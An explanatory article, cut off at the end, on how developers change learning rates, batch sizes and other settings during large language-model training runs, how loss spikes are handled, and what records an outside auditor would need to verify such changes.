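# Changing training settings during large AI training runs, and whether the changes can be audited

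## What is fixed before a training run and what can change during it

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the network text in small portions and, after each portion, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's predictions. One run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more and can occupy hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks.

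A run also has hyperparameters, which are settings that the developers choose and the network does not learn, such as how large each shift should be, how much text goes into a portion, and where the text comes from. Some are hard to change once training has begun. The number of layers usually stays fixed, because weights trained for one network do not fit a network of another shape. Others are numbers in a configuration file that an engineer can change between steps. A *mid-run change* is any change to a hyperparameter, the data, the loss or the architecture after training has begun.

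### One training step

θₜ denotes all the model weights at step t. The program first draws a batch, a set of examples from the training data. The data come from several sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and the data mixture sets the share of each. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents the mixture as a list of nonnegative sampling weights k₁, …, kₙ, one per source, that sum to 1. The weight kᵢ is the probability that an example comes from source i. Because the weights sum to 1, increasing the share of code reduces the share of at least one other source.

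The network then makes its predictions for the batch, and the program computes the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are poor. In a language model the main term measures how little probability the network gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. Many runs add further terms, each multiplied by its own loss weight λ:

Lₜ(θ) = average over the batch of [ λ₁ℓ₁(x; θ) + λ₂ℓ₂(x; θ) + … ]

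*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a pretraining run in which an extra loss term for predicting several tokens ahead had a weight of 0.3 in the first stage and 0.1 in the second.

From the loss the program computes the gradient, ∇Lₜ(θₜ), which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. (The overall size of this long list of numbers is the gradient norm, which engineers watch as a warning of instability.) Finally the optimizer, the part of the program that decides the actual shift, turns the gradient into a direction uₜ and moves the weights:

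θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · uₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate. In the simplest optimizer, uₜ is the gradient, so a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001 lower the weight by 0.0005.

Each of the four settings affects a different part of this step. The mixture determines which examples are likely to be in the batch. The batch size is the number of examples in the average, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but requires more computation per step. The loss weights determine how much each term contributes to the gradient, and the learning rate scales the whole update. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its SmolLM3 model, includes a small trial that shows how much the learning rate matters. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model four times, changing only the learning rate. At 0.05, the loss rose sharply almost immediately and never recovered. At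 0.0001, training was stable but slow, while 0.0005 and 0.005 worked about equally well.

### Optimizer state, checkpoints and stages

Most optimizers store information from earlier steps. According to the tutorial for the software library PyTorch, momentum pushes the weights in the direction that the gradients have mostly pointed over several steps. Adam, whose variant AdamW is the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and takes smaller steps where those have been large. These stored averages are the optimizer state. Adam therefore adjusts its updates at every step even while ηₜ stays constant. This adjustment is part of the update rule, so it does not count as a change of setting.

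A checkpoint is a saved state of the run from which training can resume. Inkawhich (2018) explains in PyTorch's guide *Saving and Loading Models* that a checkpoint must hold the optimizer state as well as the weights, and is often two to three times the size of the model alone. The saved optimizer state also lists the hyperparameters in force, including the learning rate. Using the model requires only the weights. A series of full checkpoints therefore preserves the learning rate at each save, but a developer who publishes only the final weights publishes none of that history. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint, which is called a rollback. The steps they abandon form a discarded branch.

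Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining covered 7.1 trillion tokens. The cooldown is the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls and the data mixture often changes too. *Jais 3* (2026), for instance, describes a family of Arabic-centred models whose learning rate stayed flat through the main stage and then fell linearly to a tenth of its peak on curated data. Terminology varies, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts such phases as part of "mid-training", along with the later lengthening of the text the model can take in. Reinforcement learning usually comes near the end, when the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers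 more likely.

It's not always obvious whether a new stage continues the old run. In the multi-stage experiments of *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), one learning-rate schedule spans all the stages, and the optimizer state carries over when the data change. Hugging Face instead started a new schedule for each stage that taught SmolLM3 to handle longer texts. Someone reading a list of stages needs to know which approach was used, because the learning rate for the same new data would be quite different.

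### Why developers change a run midway

Almost every large run varies its learning rate on purpose. This is good practice because high rates work well early, when the weights are far from good values, but cause instability later. Unplanned changes happen largely because of cost, since a team that cannot repeat a run has to repair it in progress or accept the result. SmolLM3 occupied 384 processors for nearly a month, and Hugging Face's engineers could not afford to repeat a run of that length just to compare learning rates. The team behind *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of French-English models, had a three-month window on one of the shared national computers it used and could not restart a failed experiment.

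Small trials also miss problems. Training at scale is prone to loss spikes, sudden rises in the loss that may fade or ruin the run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an older example, in which the original design of the language model BERT performed well at 336 million parameters but a larger version needed a rearranged architecture to train stably. Trials can also fail to reveal bugs. Hugging Face's trials for SmolLM3 had looked promising, but about one trillion tokens into the full run the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point. The cause was a fault in how the software set the initial random weights across processors. The trials had contained the same fault, but their results had seemed reasonable. In this case the team did start again, after training on roughly a tenth of the planned 11 trillion tokens.

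Better trials could prevent much of the need to change settings during a run, if Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are right. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers tune them too little. They found that small models are more sensitive to their settings: the share of randomly chosen configurations that landed close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They recovered an accurate law for how loss falls with scale when they tried 256 configurations per model size, but no law was visible with only 4. This is good evidence that careful tuning gives a better starting recipe. But their largest model had 268 million parameters, and they measured the loss at the end of short runs. They did not test for software faults or instabilities that appear only in much larger and longer runs, so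 there is still a case for being able to intervene during a run.

### Three kinds of change

Let h(t) stand for any setting at step t: the learning rate, the batch size, one of the mixture weights, a loss weight.

A **scheduled change** follows

h(t) = f(t)

where the developers fixed the function f before the run. Nothing measured during training appears in it. In *Step 3.5 Flash* the learning rate climbs in a straight line from 0 to 0.00025 over the first 2,000 steps, so f(t) = 0.00025 · t/2000 for that stretch. Anyone holding the formula can work out before training starts that the rate at step 500 will be 0.0000625.

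**Rule-based feedback** follows

h(t) = g(t, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁)

where m₁, …, mₜ₋₁ are measurements from the run so far, such as losses, gradient norms or test scores, and the developers fixed the rule g in advance. Nobody can list the values beforehand, but anyone with the rule and the measurements can compute them afterwards. PyTorch's *ReduceLROnPlateau* is a ready-made rule of this type. By default it multiplies the learning rate by 0.1 once a chosen measurement, usually the loss on held-out data, has gone more than ten checks in a row without beating its previous best by at least 0.01%. The rule has a memory of its own (the best value so far and the count of failed checks), so an exact resumption needs that saved as well.

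A **discretionary change** has no written g; a person or an AI agent looks at the run and decides. The *Gaperon* team watched its models' test scores and lowered the learning rate when the scores stopped improving. For the smallest model, the rate went from 0.0003 to 0.0001 after 700 billion tokens. The team's standard cut was a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but it did not publish a threshold that defined a plateau, so the timing was a matter of judgement.

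Control engineers would call the scheduled setting open-loop and the rule-based one closed-loop. The scheduled setting works like a heating timer, the rule-based one works like a thermostat, and a discretionary change is like a person turning the dial by hand.

Some real cases are hard to classify. In the warmup–stable–decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil model, notes that this schedule is attractive because the length of the run can stay open, since a short decay can finish the model from any checkpoint in the constant stretch. The whole curve is scheduled if the plan fixes the step at which the decay begins, but the start of the decay is discretionary if engineers choose it while watching the loss, even if they specified the decay's shape in advance. Changes made by an AI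 agent can also be discretionary. In *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025), a language model read the training log at every step and doubled the learning rate, halved it or left it alone. These choices belong with discretion because nobody can tell in advance, from reading the model and its prompt, which loss values will make it halve the rate, and a written rule is useful mostly because it makes such predictions possible. In a narrow sense, a frozen model with a fixed prompt is still a function of past measurements, and hence a g, at least if its sampling is also fixed.

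Other classifications in the literature overlap with this one without matching it. Chen and colleagues divide mixtures into static and dynamic, based on whether the mixture changes, regardless of the cause. Hugging Face separates interventions planned from the start from reactive ones, and its reactive category includes both changes triggered by an automatic rule and those based on an engineer's hunch. Whether a change counts as schedule, rule or discretion depends on what the developers had written down before the step in question, since any of the three could produce the same sequence of values.

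### What an auditor can ask

An outsider trying to understand a mid-run change can ask what changed, why the developers changed it, and whether their account is true. A record of the changes covers only the first of these. The system that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, keeps a history of the run's branches and of every command, including its action and parameters, such as a new learning rate. Someone could use this history to repeat the interventions, but it does not include the engineer's reasons.

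The evidence needed to explain a change depends on the kind of change. Explaining a scheduled change requires the plan and any trials that led to it. Rule-based feedback requires the rule and the measurements that triggered it. A discretionary change requires a statement from whoever made the decision, which is stronger evidence if they wrote it before seeing the results. The loss curve is of limited help afterwards. When the cooldown of *Agaram 2.5B* began, the learning rate started to fall, the data mixture changed and the texts became longer, all at once. The loss dropped, but the model's developers state that the curve does not show how much each change contributed, so the drop is not enough to justify any one of them.

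A log can be complete and give sensible reasons but still be untrue, because somebody could have edited both the entries and the reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and gives a training-compute figure as an example. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. For the *Gaperon* learning-rate cut, the published table gives the new rate and the point at which it took effect, and a note beside it gives the reason, a plateau. A reader can check whether the published scores had flattened, but those scores also come from the developers. To confirm that the training program really used 0.0001 from that point on, an auditor would need the checkpoints or a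 way of recomputing the steps.

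## Changing the learning rate and the batch size

Developers usually start a large run with a formula for the learning rate, and some formulas leave more open until later than others. Let η_max be the peak rate, η_min the floor at the end, W the length of the warmup and T the length of the whole run, counted in steps or tokens. Warmup is a straight line up from zero, which gives the optimizer time to build up its running averages before the steps get large:

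η(t) = η_max · t / W  for t < W

Cosine decay then follows half a wave from the peak down to the floor:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · [1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W))]  for W ≤ t ≤ T

T enters every value after the warmup, so the developers need the total token budget before they can compute even the first decaying step. Warmup–stable–decay instead holds the peak until some point S and then comes down over a length D:

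η(t) = η_max  for W ≤ t < S

η(t) = η_max − (η_max − η_min) · (t − S) / D  for S ≤ t ≤ S + D

The decay here is linear, but other shapes also work. The schedule before S does not depend on the length of the run, so developers can choose S after training has started.

### Extending a run

Suppose a team plans a run of 400 billion tokens with cosine decay from 0.00045 to 0.000045. Ignoring warmup, the learning rate is 0.000045 + ½ · 0.000405 · (1 + cos(πt)), where t is the fraction of the run completed. At 200 billion tokens, halfway through, the rate is about 0.000248. The team then gets more computing time and doubles the token budget, so 200 billion tokens is now a quarter of the run, and the formula gives about 0.000391. If an engineer enters the new budget in the configuration file at that point, the learning rate jumps by 58% from one step to the next, although nobody has edited the peak,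 the floor or the shape of the curve.

The team could avoid the jump by finishing the old curve and continuing at the minimum learning rate, or by starting a new decay curve from 0.000248. Each option trains a different model, but any of them could easily be described as "cosine decay over 800 billion tokens". Extending a run is therefore itself a hyperparameter change. It may also mean that the planned data order is no longer the best one, since *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) finds that the best order depends on how strongly the learning rate decays. With warmup–stable–decay, the rate at 200 billion tokens would be 0.00045 under either budget, as long as the decay had not begun.

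This flexibility might slightly reduce performance. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, compared schedules and concluded in its *Selected Experiment Reports* that cosine was best but that warmup–stable–decay "isn't terrible". Neither schedule is optimal, and researchers have begun to compute better ones. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) describes a search that starts from a good constant rate in a mathematical model of training and adjusts the rate at each of 1,000 steps to lower the final loss. The search quickly added a decay at the end, and could then also raise the rate before the decay.

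*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) applies a similar idea to real language models. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted a law to the loss curves of 24,000-step runs and used it to compute a schedule for 72,000 steps. This schedule beat a cosine schedule by an average of 1.03 points on benchmarks. A schedule like this has no simple formula, but it is still a scheduled change because the developers can write down all 72,000 values before the run starts.

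### Why the batch size grows

Developers usually lower the learning rate late in a run and raise the batch size. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5 among the large models whose developers increased the batch size during pretraining. Early in a run, a few examples are enough to estimate a useful gradient, so a large batch wastes data. Later, the gradient's signal weakens relative to the noise, so averaging over more examples helps.

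Wang and colleagues make this precise with a law for the expected loss (above the lowest achievable level) after training time t at a constant learning rate η:

loss(t) ≈ t^(−s) + η σ² ∫₀ᵗ K(t − τ) / b(τ) dτ

The first term is what the model still has to learn. It shrinks with training time, but slowly if the task is hard (small s). The second term adds up the noise from every earlier moment τ, where σ² is the noise in the data. A larger batch b(τ) reduces the noise added at that moment. The factor K shrinks as the noise gets older, so noise from early small batches has mostly faded by the end. On a hard task with a fixed amount of data, it is therefore best to keep batches small for most of the run, which allows more steps, and switch to large batches late.

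Wang and colleagues tested switching to larger batches on language models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion tokens, and late switching beat both constant batches and early switching throughout. After a switch, the loss quickly joined the curve of a run that had used large batches all along. *Hop, skip, jump to Convergence* (Subramanian, Ganapathiraman and Barrett, 2024) reports a related effect for the learning rate, in which loss curves that start from the same weights move closer together after a switch. Both results are encouraging for developers who want to change settings midway, but because the trace of a change fades, an outsider will find it harder to work out from the later part of a loss curve when the change took place.

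### DeepSeek-V4's schedules

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion). In both runs, the learning rate followed a warmup–stable–decay schedule with a cosine-shaped decay.

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00027 | 0.0002 |
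| Final learning rate | 0.000027 | 0.00002 |
| Largest batch, in tokens | 75.5 million | 94.4 million |

Flash's learning rate rose over 2,000 warmup steps, stayed at its peak "for most of the training", and decayed near the end. The batch grew from "a small size" to its maximum and stayed there for most of the run. DeepSeek describes Pro's learning-rate strategy as largely the same.

These descriptions leave out the token count at which the decay began, the starting batch size, and the points at which the batch grew. Since no batch in Flash's run exceeded 75.5 million tokens, a reader can work out that the 2,000 warmup steps covered at most 151 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of the run. The start of the decay can't be worked out in a similar way, because "most of the training" could mean 60% or 95%. That point matters beyond the learning rate, since DeepSeek also lowered the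 weight of one loss term when the decay started. DeepSeek describes an automatic response to loss spikes, but in its description of the schedules it doesn't say whether the decay began at a step fixed in advance or when the team decided it was time.

### How Marin 8B changed as it went

Marin published much more about its 8-billion-parameter model. The developers started without a full recipe and expected to adapt. Marin wrote in its retrospective that the run's phases "were not planned in advance".

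| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Learning rate | Batch, in millions of tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | 0.001, with short regular decays | 4.2 | Starting recipe |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | 0.0017 | 12.6 | Larger cluster became available |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | 0.0017 falling to 0.00017 | 12.6 | Main dataset running out |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Back up to 0.0017 over 2,000 steps, then constant | 12.6 | More time for training |
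| Starling | 11.1 to 12.4 | 0.0017 falling to 0.000017 | 16.8 | Time running out |
| Deeper Starling | 12.4 to 12.7 | 0.000017 | 16.8 | Loss still falling |

Marin's engineers used the short decays in the first phase to measure progress. They think of the loss as having two parts. A "river" part falls slowly as the model learns, and a "hill" part comes from the weights bouncing around because the steps are large. Lowering the learning rate removes most of the hill part and shows how much the model has learned. For the first 200,000 steps, they decayed the rate for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000. One engineer then worried that the test losses weren't improving much, and the team switched to 2,000 steps out of every 20,000. The loss dropped further on text that resembled the training data but rose on some other collections, including Twitter posts. The engineers eventually traced the rise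 to stray spaces at the ends of the test texts.

When the team moved to the larger cluster, it tripled the batch size and multiplied the learning rate by about √3, following a common rule for Adam that the rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. The retrospective's overview instead says the batch size grew by 50%. The tripling is correct, because a 50% increase would have called for a learning rate of about 0.0012, and the batch sizes elsewhere in the document fit a tripling. Redundant records are useful because they help resolve such contradictions, and Marin itself warns that an account written after the run may contain minor inaccuracies.

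Most of the reasons in the table have to do with processors, data and time. An outsider with a complete record of the losses and gradient norms could not have derived the decision to start Jellyfish or Phoenix, because it was prompted by a shrinking supply of text or a longer allocation of computing time. The most drastic of these changes was the rewarming at the start of Phoenix, which raised the learning rate tenfold on a model that had just finished a cooldown. The engineers expected a substantial loss spike. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown.

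One setting in the final phase came from runs that don't lead to the final model. While Phoenix was under way, the team lowered the Jellyfish model's learning rate further in a side run, and the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer state didn't help, nor did removing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. A second side run with more detailed measurements showed that the weights of the output layer were growing out of control, and adding a small loss term that penalised large outputs fixed the problem. The team put the same term into Starling. Someone who examined only the steps leading to the final model would see this term appear at 11.1 trillion tokens but would find no evidence in the earlier steps to support adding it.

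The finished model averaged 66.6 on Marin's benchmark suite, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. This shows that a run can succeed with this many changes, but not that the changes helped, since nobody trained a second model on a fixed plan for comparison, and Marin notes that test questions had leaked into the training data of several of the models.

### OPT-175B and the schedule that did not hold

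Marin's team changed its settings mostly because its circumstances changed. Meta's engineers had more trouble training OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, in the months before its release in 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes their plan to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over 2,000 steps, then lower it linearly to a tenth of that over 300 billion tokens. They also planned to keep the batch size at 2 million tokens throughout, and did.

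The learning rate did not follow the planned schedule. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes from a talk by Susan Zhang, who helped lead the work. Five engineers had about 1,000 processors for three months, and they calculated that the training would take 33 days without interruption. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, in which they tried settings, often reverted them, and found a bug in the code that divided the model among processors. The eleventh attempt was the first they meant as a full run, and instabilities still appeared in the twelfth.

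Sometimes the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and did not recover. The engineers then restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which let training continue. They chose a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and where the signals in the network's last layer shrank after the restart instead of growing without limit. The loss scale is a multiplier that keeps very small gradients from vanishing in low-precision arithmetic, and it tended to crash to zero around a divergence. The team also tried a simpler optimizer without Adam's running averages, but progress stalled and the engineers switched back.

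The paper plots the resulting learning rate as the "empirical LR schedule". In the terms used here, it was a scheduled change with discretionary changes made on top of it. Zhang and colleagues describe what they looked at but give no rule for the size of each cut. According to Teague, the team settled most decisions by debate and had no formal process for experiments. The team also took the unusual step of publishing its logbook, which gives details that the paper omits.

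Hardware failures also interrupted the run, causing at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT 175B*, a set of notes on the run, estimates that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. Engineers can edit the configuration at any manual restart, so an auditor of such a run would have to separate the restarts that changed a setting from the many that only replaced a broken machine.

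### Cutting the rate when the loss stops improving

*Gaperon*'s engineers decided by eye when their scores had flattened. A plateau rule such as PyTorch's *ReduceLROnPlateau* instead cuts the rate after too many checks in a row without a new best loss. By default, a new best must be more than 0.01% below the old one, and the rule allows ten failed checks in a row before it cuts the rate at the next failure. If the best loss is 2.5, a new best must be below 2.49975. If the loss falls by 0.0001 between checks, it passes that threshold at the third check and the rule never triggers. If it falls by only 0.00002, it would need thirteen checks, so the program cuts the rate at the eleventh even though the loss has been falling the whole time. Checking five times less often would have prevented the cut. An auditor needs the margin, the limit and the interval between checks, as well as the losses,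 to recompute the decision.

Plateau rules can also cut the learning rate too early. At a high rate, the measured loss can look flat while the model is still making progress along the river. Cutting the rate then makes the loss drop suddenly, mostly by removing the hill, which a cut at any time would have done. The drop therefore doesn't show that the cut was well timed, and afterwards the model moves along the river in smaller steps. This may be one reason developers of large models prefer to hold the rate high and decay it once.

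### Population-based training

Researchers at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017 to find a schedule and train a model at the same time. The program trains several copies of a network in parallel, each with its own learning rate and other settings, and periodically ranks them. It replaces the weights and settings of a copy near the bottom with those of one near the top, then changes the new settings slightly, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2. All the copies then continue training until the next ranking.

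The copy that wins the search descends from a series of earlier copies, and the settings used along that line form a schedule that nobody wrote in advance. During the search, changes to these settings are rule-based feedback, and to explain a single value an auditor would need the scores of all the copies and the random numbers used in the adjustments. Developers can also freeze the schedule and use it to train a new model from scratch. In that second run, the same values are a scheduled change, and an auditor can check them against a list.

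The method's main weakness is that it favors short-term gains. Copies that have just lowered their learning rate get an immediate drop in loss and win the next ranking, even if a higher rate would eventually have led to a better model. Training ten copies also takes roughly ten times the computation, which is hard to justify for a model that developers can barely afford to train once.

AI agents can do less compute-intensive tests within a single run. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), an agent training an image generator called SiT measured whether consecutive gradients pointed the same way for each group of weights. Gradients that keep reversing suggest that the steps are overshooting. For one group, the cosine between consecutive gradients was still about −0.22, so after update 7,506 the agent halved that group's learning rate, from 0.3 to 0.15 times the official value.

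An agent training another model, RAEv2, alternated between two learning rates for a few hundred updates each, in the order A, B, A. Because A ran both before and after B, the general decline in loss over time could not by itself make B look better. The agent had thought 1.5 times the original rate was best, but it switched to 2 times after the test contradicted this. Both agents stated their reasons along with the change. Their choices were still discretionary, but somebody else could repeat the measurements behind them.

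### Choosing the batch size by rule

COPUS, a system that Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, applies rule-based feedback to the batch size. It estimates the gradient noise scale φ, which is the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. For each possible batch size B it then computes a score:

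score = throughput · (1 + φ) / (B + φ) · √B

Throughput is the number of examples the hardware processes per second, which the developers measure beforehand for every configuration. The fraction is the progress per example, which falls as B grows beyond φ. The factor √B appears because COPUS raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Marin does. The program switches only if the best score is at least 10% higher than the current one, and it never more than doubles the batch size at a time.

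With φ = 100 and equal throughput, for example, a batch of 16 scores 3.48 and a batch of 32 scores 4.33. That is 24% higher, so COPUS would double the batch and multiply the learning rate by 1.41. The advantage would be greater on hardware that has higher throughput with the larger batch. The same rule can therefore produce different schedules on different clusters, and recomputing a decision requires the throughput table as well as the noise estimates. COPUS can also change how it divides the model among processors, and that decision also depends on the run's elapsed time.

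Sakip and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Training the 3-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.75 took 67.3 minutes with the best fixed batch size, 59.0 with the better of two versions that adapted only the batch size, and 54.9 with the full COPUS system. Across the four setups, COPUS was on average 3.9% to 8.0% faster than the fastest alternative. The model sizes are modern, but the runs were very short. The longest covered 328 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all of them fell in the early period when the ideal batch size changes fastest. It is still unknown whether such a rule would beat a good fixed schedule over a full pretraining run.

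The loss curves from these experiments show occasional brief spikes, most visibly when the batch grows. All the spikes disappeared within a few steps without intervention. Sakip and colleagues attribute the spikes at these transitions to a delay in Adam. The learning rate goes up immediately with the batch, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects the old batch size. Each step keeps 95% of the old average, so new gradients take about 14 steps to make up half of it. In the meantime, some updates are too large and the loss jumps. They did not test this explanation in a separate experiment.

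When Marin tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate, it neither reset the optimizer nor repeated the warmup, and the loss spiked briefly near the start of the phase. Marin's engineers attributed the spike to a correction they made at the same time to how the model encodes word positions, but they did not investigate. The changes to the batch size and learning rate could also have caused it. Marin published when it made all these changes, so readers can at least identify both possible causes. A similar spike in DeepSeek-V4's loss curve would be harder to interpret because DeepSeek did not publish when it increased the batch size.

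## Clipping, skipped steps and rollbacks after loss spikes

Loss spikes that follow an increase in batch size usually fade within a few steps. Spikes also appear when nobody has changed a setting, and some of those never fade. Developers can respond by limiting the size of an update, skipping it, going back to an earlier checkpoint, leaving out some of the data or altering the network. Many of these responses are automatic, so a run can contain far more of them than deliberate changes to the learning rate.

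### What counts as a spike

The training loss moves up and down a little at every step, so a spike has to stand out from that noise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, scores each step as follows:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

Here yₜ is the loss at step t, mₜ is the median loss over a preceding stretch equal to 1% of the run, and MADₜ is the median distance between the losses in that stretch and mₜ. The factor 1.4826 puts the denominator on the same scale as a standard deviation. A spike begins when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. Medians work well here because a few extreme losses barely change them, whereas a mean and standard deviation would grow after each spike and could make the next one harder to detect.

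Two loss spikes in the team's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, differed widely in size and duration. In one, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. The other began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had not recovered when that branch of the run ended at step 84,547.

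Whether the loss recovers after a spike matters more than how high it rises. Sakip and colleagues note that recent teams distinguish narrow spikes, which fade by themselves, from wide ones, and roll back automatically only for the wide ones. The spike that most alarmed the engineers of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was small, but the loss then settled at a higher level than before.

### Warning signs

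The loss jumps after a bad update has already changed the weights. Marin's engineers repeatedly saw an unusually large update, then a large gradient norm, then a high loss. The delay in Adam's averages can produce this order even when the batch size stays the same, because the first larger gradient after many small ones causes an oversized step. The changed weights then fit the next batch poorly.

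The gradient norm gives little advance warning of a loss spike. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the 375B run. When the log gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher than usual, the odds of a spike were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable predictive value, and ten steps is enough time for a program to react but hardly enough for a person. The team also cautions that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it.

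Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, found a much earlier sign of one particular fault. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and deliberately damaged the arithmetic in its attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. With the worst damage, the loss started to rise around step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and the gradient norm were still falling and a benchmark score was still improving, but the changes to the attention weights over the previous 500 steps had become concentrated in fewer directions. The stable rank of these changes, which measures how widely they spread across directions, was 51% of its value in an undamaged run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was 96% of its undamaged value, because the large random values from the start of training masked the recent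 changes.

That is about 4,000 steps of warning, but Huang and colleagues knew which fault to look for and had a healthy run for comparison. They point out that healthy updates can also be concentrated, so the number is hard to interpret without a baseline. A team that can afford only one large run doesn't have that baseline.

Another slow fault builds up in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that adding the same amount to every logit can change the predictions because of rounding. Without rounding, the shift would have no effect, because only the differences between logits matter. Most large runs do this calculation in a 16-bit format, in which the gaps between representable values widen as numbers grow. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just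 above 1, but 8 apart just above 1,024. Suppose two tokens have logits 0 and 1, which give them probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they round to the same number and the probabilities become 50% each.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting failures time-bomb spikes, because a run can look healthy for most of its length and then deteriorate permanently. In very small models (28 million parameters) at a very high learning rate, all five runs with the usual 16-bit arithmetic failed this way, while none of the five with a 32-bit output layer did. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so a program that occasionally recomputed the logits at higher precision could give a warning. The growing output layer that Marin's engineers found in a side run of their 8B model may have been a related fault.

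### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold c:

g′ = g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

The norm ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient g. With a threshold of c = 1, clipping leaves a gradient of norm 0.5 unchanged and multiplies one of norm 4 by 0.25, which shrinks it to norm 1 without changing its direction. Clipping also protects later steps, because the outlier enters Adam's running averages at its reduced size.

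A threshold of 1.0 is common, but its effect depends on how large the gradients usually are. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gensyn trained so that outsiders can replay any step. Its median gradient norm was 0.129, so a gradient had to be almost eight times the typical size before clipping affected it, which happened in 343 of 80,957 steps. In Marin's 32B run, where norms were typically around 0.2, a gradient five times that size could still pass unchanged. The engineers therefore cut the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400, but the loss spikes continued.

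Lowering the clipping threshold may help less than expected, partly because Adam largely ignores the overall scale of the gradients. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, the running average and the number Adam divides it by shrink together, and the update stays the same. Clipping only helps against gradients that are large compared with those at nearby steps. It also can't repair weights that have already drifted into an unstable region. The K2 Team clipped at 1.0 throughout the 375B run and still counted hundreds of spikes.

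Clipping by the global norm also shrinks normal gradients when one part of the network has a spike. If that part has a gradient of norm 10 and everything else together has 0.2, the global norm is about 10, and a threshold of 1 cuts every gradient to about a tenth of its size. In *Reactive Optimizers*, an AI agent training the image generator SiT ran into this problem. It traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes it had logged to the component that encodes how much noise is in the image. The agent then gave each block of weights its own threshold, based on that block's recent gradient norms, and kept the old global threshold as a backstop.

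### Skipping steps

A skip rule leaves the weights unchanged when something looks wrong. The OPEN-1B program skipped five steps whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. This happened twice, at step 1,782 (norm 5.78) and step 43,737 (norm 6.88), so the program skipped 10 of the 80,957 updates. At 4.7 million tokens per step, those 10 updates represent about 0.01% of the training text.

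The rule is simple enough to check against the published statistics, and the two do not quite match. The largest norm of the run was 7.06, at step 247, but Donaghy and colleagues list no skip there. An auditor who applied the rule as written would therefore expect at least one more skip than they list. The rule may have been inactive during warmup, when large gradients are common, although they do not mention such an exception.

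It is impossible to tell whether the two skips prevented anything, since nobody trained a copy that took those steps. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the run's isolated large gradients to odd batches, such as ones with very repetitive text, and not to instability. The calm of the released run owes more to two faults that they had found and fixed in other runs:

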